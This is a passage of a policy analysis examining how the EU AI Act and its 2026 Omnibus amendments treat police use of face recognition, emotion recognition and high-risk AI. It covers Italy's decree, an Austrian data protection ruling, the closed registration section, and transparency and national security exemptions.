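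The government adopted the decree on 4 August with additional safeguards, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Prosecutors and judges both have a role in authorising face recognition. Police may keep footage from marches and stadiums for up to seven days, but may run face recognition on it only after a crime. They may use post RBI only to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion, not to search large image archives for a suspect. This last rule is stricter than Article 26(10), so at least one part of the decree does what EDRi hoped national laws would do.

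Other parts of the decree are weaker. Police must ask the public prosecutor for permission to use live RBI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Real-time facial recognition*. A judge's approval would be a better check, because a prosecutor who leads an investigation has a stake in its success. Il Sole 24 Ore also notes that the decree leaves unclear when police may keep images they collected without the required authorisation. Under the AI Act they must delete everything if the authority refuses permission, so reading the Italian clause broadly would probably break EU law.

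Italy has since switched on live face recognition, McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*. Whether this is legal depends on how police use it, because each use needs an "express and specific authorisation" (European Commission, *Recital 35*). Cameras that look for suspects around the clock would violate this requirement, but a system that police activate for one approved search could comply.

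Five years after the Garante blocked Sari, Italian police have live face recognition and a law that permits it. This fits EDRi's prediction that the exceptions would help legitimise the technology, although the police wanted it before the Act existed. The Act also gave the Commission and Forza Italia grounds to object, and the government added safeguards after they objected.

### A protester in Vienna

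In March 2023 police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later compared his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. He learned of the face recognition only when he requested his data. The digital rights group epicenter.works then complained to the Austrian data protection authority on his behalf.

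The authority ruled against the police, epicenter.works reported in July 2026 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The police had relied on a general provision that parliament originally wrote for fingerprint records. EU data protection rules for police require a national law that defines the purposes of such processing and contains safeguards. The authority agreed with the group that internal police rules are not enough. epicenter.works concludes that every search since 2020 based only on this provision was illegal.

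The ruling supports the argument that other laws still protect people where the AI Act does not. But the protection came years late, and Austria could probably legalise such searches by passing a more precise law. Article 26(10) might not have helped the man even if it had already applied. If police had objective facts linking the person in the photo to an offence, they could have treated the search as an initial identification, which needs no authorisation.

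Large databases also make false matches likely when police search for a single face. At the invented error rate used above, comparing one photo with 600,000 faces would produce at least one false match in about 45% of searches. epicenter.works describes another Austrian whom face recognition software wrongly identified as the leader of a criminal organisation, and who spent two months in prison. The AI Act forbids decisions against someone based solely on a match, but this helps only if the officers and judges who check the match are prepared to reject it.

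### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The Act's other biometric bans also allow some police use. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions only in workplaces and education, so police may still use it, for instance on suspects, as a high-risk system. EDRi calls such tools pseudoscientific. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. EDRi objects that the list omits gender, health and disability. The article exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". If that phrase covers only the sorting of stored images, the exemption is modest, but if it covers any categorisation by police, the ban hardly applies to them. Italy's draft decree had an article on labelling and categorising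 biometric data, which Padella also listed among the decree's most sensitive points.

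## What police need not disclose: registration, transparency and national security

EDRi wanted the public to be able to find out about the police AI that the AI Act leaves legal. Its September 2023 statement, which Statewatch published, called for police, migration and national security authorities to have "an equal duty" to register high-risk systems in the EU database. That duty would now cover predictive tools that are high-risk rather than banned. EDRi and its allies reasoned that these authorities have the most power over people and so need the most scrutiny. They also wanted companies that supply the police to register publicly, arguing that policing is a government function and should put human rights standards before profit.

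The adopted Act does make police and their suppliers register, but not on equal terms.

### The closed section

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71* gives the European Commission the job of setting up and maintaining the register. Anyone should be able to search the public part by keyword, free of charge, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 49(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, puts high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a "secure non-public section" and shortens the list of things to register.

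Suppose a public employment agency uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a police force uses one to score detained suspects on their likelihood of reoffending. The table compares the two systems' registration entries, based on Article 49(4) and the list of fields in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

| Information | Employment agency's system | Police system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and name of the system | Public | Closed section |
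| Intended purpose | Public | Closed section |
| Outline of the data it uses and how it works | Public | Not registered |
| Whether it is in use or withdrawn | Public | Closed section |
| EU countries where it is available | Public | Closed section |
| Instructions for use | Public | Not registered |
| Authority that uses it | Public | Closed section |
| Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Public | Not registered |
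| Summary of the data protection impact assessment | Public | Not registered |

So the public can learn nothing from the register about the police system, including that it exists.

The Commission and the national authorities that supervise police AI under Article 74(8) can see the closed entries. These authorities are either data protection authorities or other bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights have no access of their own. They can request documents under Article 77, but since the AI Omnibus they have to go through the supervising authority. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper with Access Now, Amnesty International and others, warns that this will cause delays, especially for bodies that monitor the police. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, fundamental rights bodies keep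 any power they have under other laws to ask the police directly. A bigger obstacle may be that an equality body is unlikely to request documents about a system if it doesn't know the system exists.

### Impact assessments that stay inside

Before using a high-risk system, a public authority writes a fundamental rights impact assessment covering who the system may affect, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it and what the authority will do if harm occurs. In its 2024 analysis on Amnesty International's site, the coalition objects that authorities have no explicit duty to decide whether the risks are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible. Negotiators also dropped a requirement to consult outsiders, such as the people affected.

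Police do not have to publish even a summary. They normally have to send the result to the supervising authority, so the secrecy is less complete than the table suggests, but the Act allows an exemption from this requirement for "exceptional reasons of public security".

The Omnibus lets authorities fill in parts of the assessment by referring to a data protection impact assessment they have already done. EDRi doesn't object to this where the two overlap, but fears that some authorities will treat the older document as a substitute. A data protection assessment often concentrates on security, and a system can store its data safely while giving unfairly high scores to one ethnic group. An employment agency that relied on the older document alone would still have to publish the summary, so critics could point out what was missing. Police don't have to publish it, so only the supervising authority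 could notice the gap.

### Providers that exempt themselves

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though the Act lists that type of use. The system must pose no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. In the 2024 analysis, the coalition calls this "a self-regulatory exercise" and blames industry lobbying. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, which limits the exemption in policing. It would not cover a tool that scores suspects, but it might cover one that checks a finished report on evidence for inconsistencies.

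According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the register, providers have to register these systems too. The Commission proposed ending that duty in the Omnibus. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a possible enforcement loophole. The duty survived the negotiations, but EDRi complains that providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system.

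This is slightly too strong. The Omnibus deletes the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries, but the provider must still name the condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on. In the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU institutions justify the cut as a way to reduce costs and make registration more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. The saving looks small, since providers still have to write the full assessment and show it to authorities on request. The cut also removes the summary that an outsider would use to check whether a system really poses no significant risk.

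Suppliers of police systems never had to register either the condition or the summary, even in the closed section. The supervising authority can therefore see that a supplier has exempted itself, but has to ask why. It can no longer see the list of countries either, because the Omnibus deleted that list for everyone.

### Telling people, and testing on them

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It also requires deployers to inform anyone they expose to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Both duties have exceptions for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. The first exception is easy to defend, because an undercover chatbot would be useless if people knew it was AI, and the exception does not cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. It is harder to see why police should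 be able to analyse the emotions of someone they are interviewing without telling them.

Article 26(11) also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For police, the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement applies instead, which lets governments delay or withhold some information to protect investigations.

The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and authorities develop and test AI under official supervision. When a project reuses personal data collected for another purpose, the supervising authority has to publish a short summary of the project, but can leave out the police's "sensitive operational data". EDRi rejected this exception in its 2023 annex because the term is vague. Outside sandboxes, providers can test a system on real people, normally with their consent. Police tests can go ahead without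 consent, and so possibly without the participants ever knowing, if asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must have no negative effect on the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards.

EDRi wanted the register to include all tests in real-world conditions. It does, but the entries on police tests are not public and leave out the summary of the test plan. The police get less special treatment here, because entries on other real-world tests are also closed to the public unless the provider agrees to publish them.

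### National security

Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act, whoever operates it, so these systems do not appear even in the closed section of the EU database. In the 2024 analysis, EDRi's coalition argues that the EU treaties do not justify such a broad exemption, and that it conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The coalition thinks governments should have to justify each exception separately, in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

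The treaties favour the governments more than this suggests, since Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The case law supports EDRi more. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned a duty on telecoms companies to hand over data, and an EU law already covered what those companies did. The Court did not decide whether legislators may leave national security out of a new law, and they probably may.

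The national security exemption also covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so face recognition software that a police force uses against both spies and burglars stays within the Act. The coalition argues more convincingly that there are no clear national procedures for checking a government's claim that a system serves only national security. A force that wrongly claimed the exemption would not have to tell the Commission or the supervising authority that the system existed.

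### Why secrecy weakens complaints

The Act gives people a right to complain to the supervising authority, and a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems. The coalition doubts that the authorities will be able to enforce the rules. It also says that public interest organisations cannot lodge complaints, but this seems to be wrong, because Article 85 allows a complaint from "any natural or legal person" who has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, including organisations such as EDRi.

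Suspects will struggle to establish grounds for a complaint about a risk score, because they have to know that the police use such a system, that the police used it in their case, and that something about it may be illegal. The register could have shown that the police use the system and provided some of what suspects need to judge whether it is legal. To find out whether the police used it in their case, suspects depend on the police or on a request for personal data, like the one the protester in Vienna made. The right to an explanation has the same weakness, because people rarely ask about software they do not know exists.

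A public register would mostly help organisations like epicenter.works, which could look up a system, read the summary of its impact assessment and complain without waiting for a victim to come forward. The protester would not have learned from it that police had searched for his face. Supervising authorities can investigate without a complaint, and they can use the closed section to decide which systems to examine. But their staff have limited time, and outside complaints are one of the main ways they learn which systems cause problems.

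### Would publication harm investigations?

The Council's worry about sensitive operational data is reasonable for some fields in the register. If the police published that a tool links burglaries by time of day and method of entry, a burglar could vary both. Instructions for use may be even more sensitive, since they can reveal when a system fails, such as in poor lighting. A product name might help a hacker look for known weaknesses.

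The danger of disclosing the other fields is much harder to see. An impact assessment summary can describe the groups at risk and the safeguards without mentioning any investigation. The countries where a system is on sale and whether it is still in use can also be listed without mentioning one.

Publishing only that a force uses a certain kind of system would rarely help a criminal. Ministers often announce these systems themselves, as Italy's interior ministry did with face recognition at the Olimpico stadium. But if police could identify who wrote anonymous dark web posts from the writing style, suspects who learned of this might disguise how they write. In such cases, a law could let the police ask the supervising authority to hold back an entry for a fixed period. The Act instead keeps every entry from the public, whether or not publishing it would do harm.

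The risk of a leak is a better explanation than secrecy from the public for why the police leave information out of the closed section. A list of how police systems across the EU work would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. That risk is a good reason to keep technical details out of a central database, but a poor one for leaving out the impact assessment summary. EDRi's demand for equal treatment goes too far, because taken literally it would make suppliers publish their instructions for use.

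### The Omnibus and the new dates

None of these entries exists yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for the uses listed in the Act, including policing, by 16 months (EDRi says 15), from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The institutions' main reason for changing the date, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex, is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, so keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026.

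EDRi thinks the Commission should have responded with guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* also criticises the weak evidence behind the changes and the lack of a proper impact assessment. Others think the Omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are largely cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

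Late standards are a good reason to postpone technical requirements such as accuracy and robustness, but a weaker reason to postpone impact assessments, because a police force can write down who its software might harm without a technical standard. It does need information from the provider, and the Omnibus also postponed the provider's duty to supply it. Lawmakers could have delayed the police's own duties for less time, but without that information the police could not have done the assessments properly straight away.

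If a provider puts a high-risk system for public authorities on the market before 2 December 2027, the provider and the authorities that use it have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the Omnibus gave providers 16 more months to qualify for it. The date when the first unit of a model went on sale determines whether the model qualifies. If a company sells face recognition software to one force in November 2027, a second force could buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

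Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that this rewards companies for selling their riskiest systems early. The incentive is weaker for police technology than for systems sold to private companies, which may never have to comply if their design stays the same.

The register is also late. The Commission now expects to open it in the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026) in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. Henning points out that the Omnibus did not postpone the duty to register, which could mean that companies have had to register since August 2026. Digital Policy Alert agrees in *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* that the duty formally applies. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the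 Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 49, which contains the duty, is in Section 5 (European Commission, *Article 49*).

The duty to register probably has no effect yet. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1, and the transitional rule for existing systems appears to cover registration too. A police force that uses a high-risk system today may therefore not have to register it until August 2030.

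The Article 5 conditions on live face recognition already apply, and they normally require police to register a system before using it. Italian police switched on their system in autumn 2026, when the register did not exist, so it is unclear how they could have met that condition.
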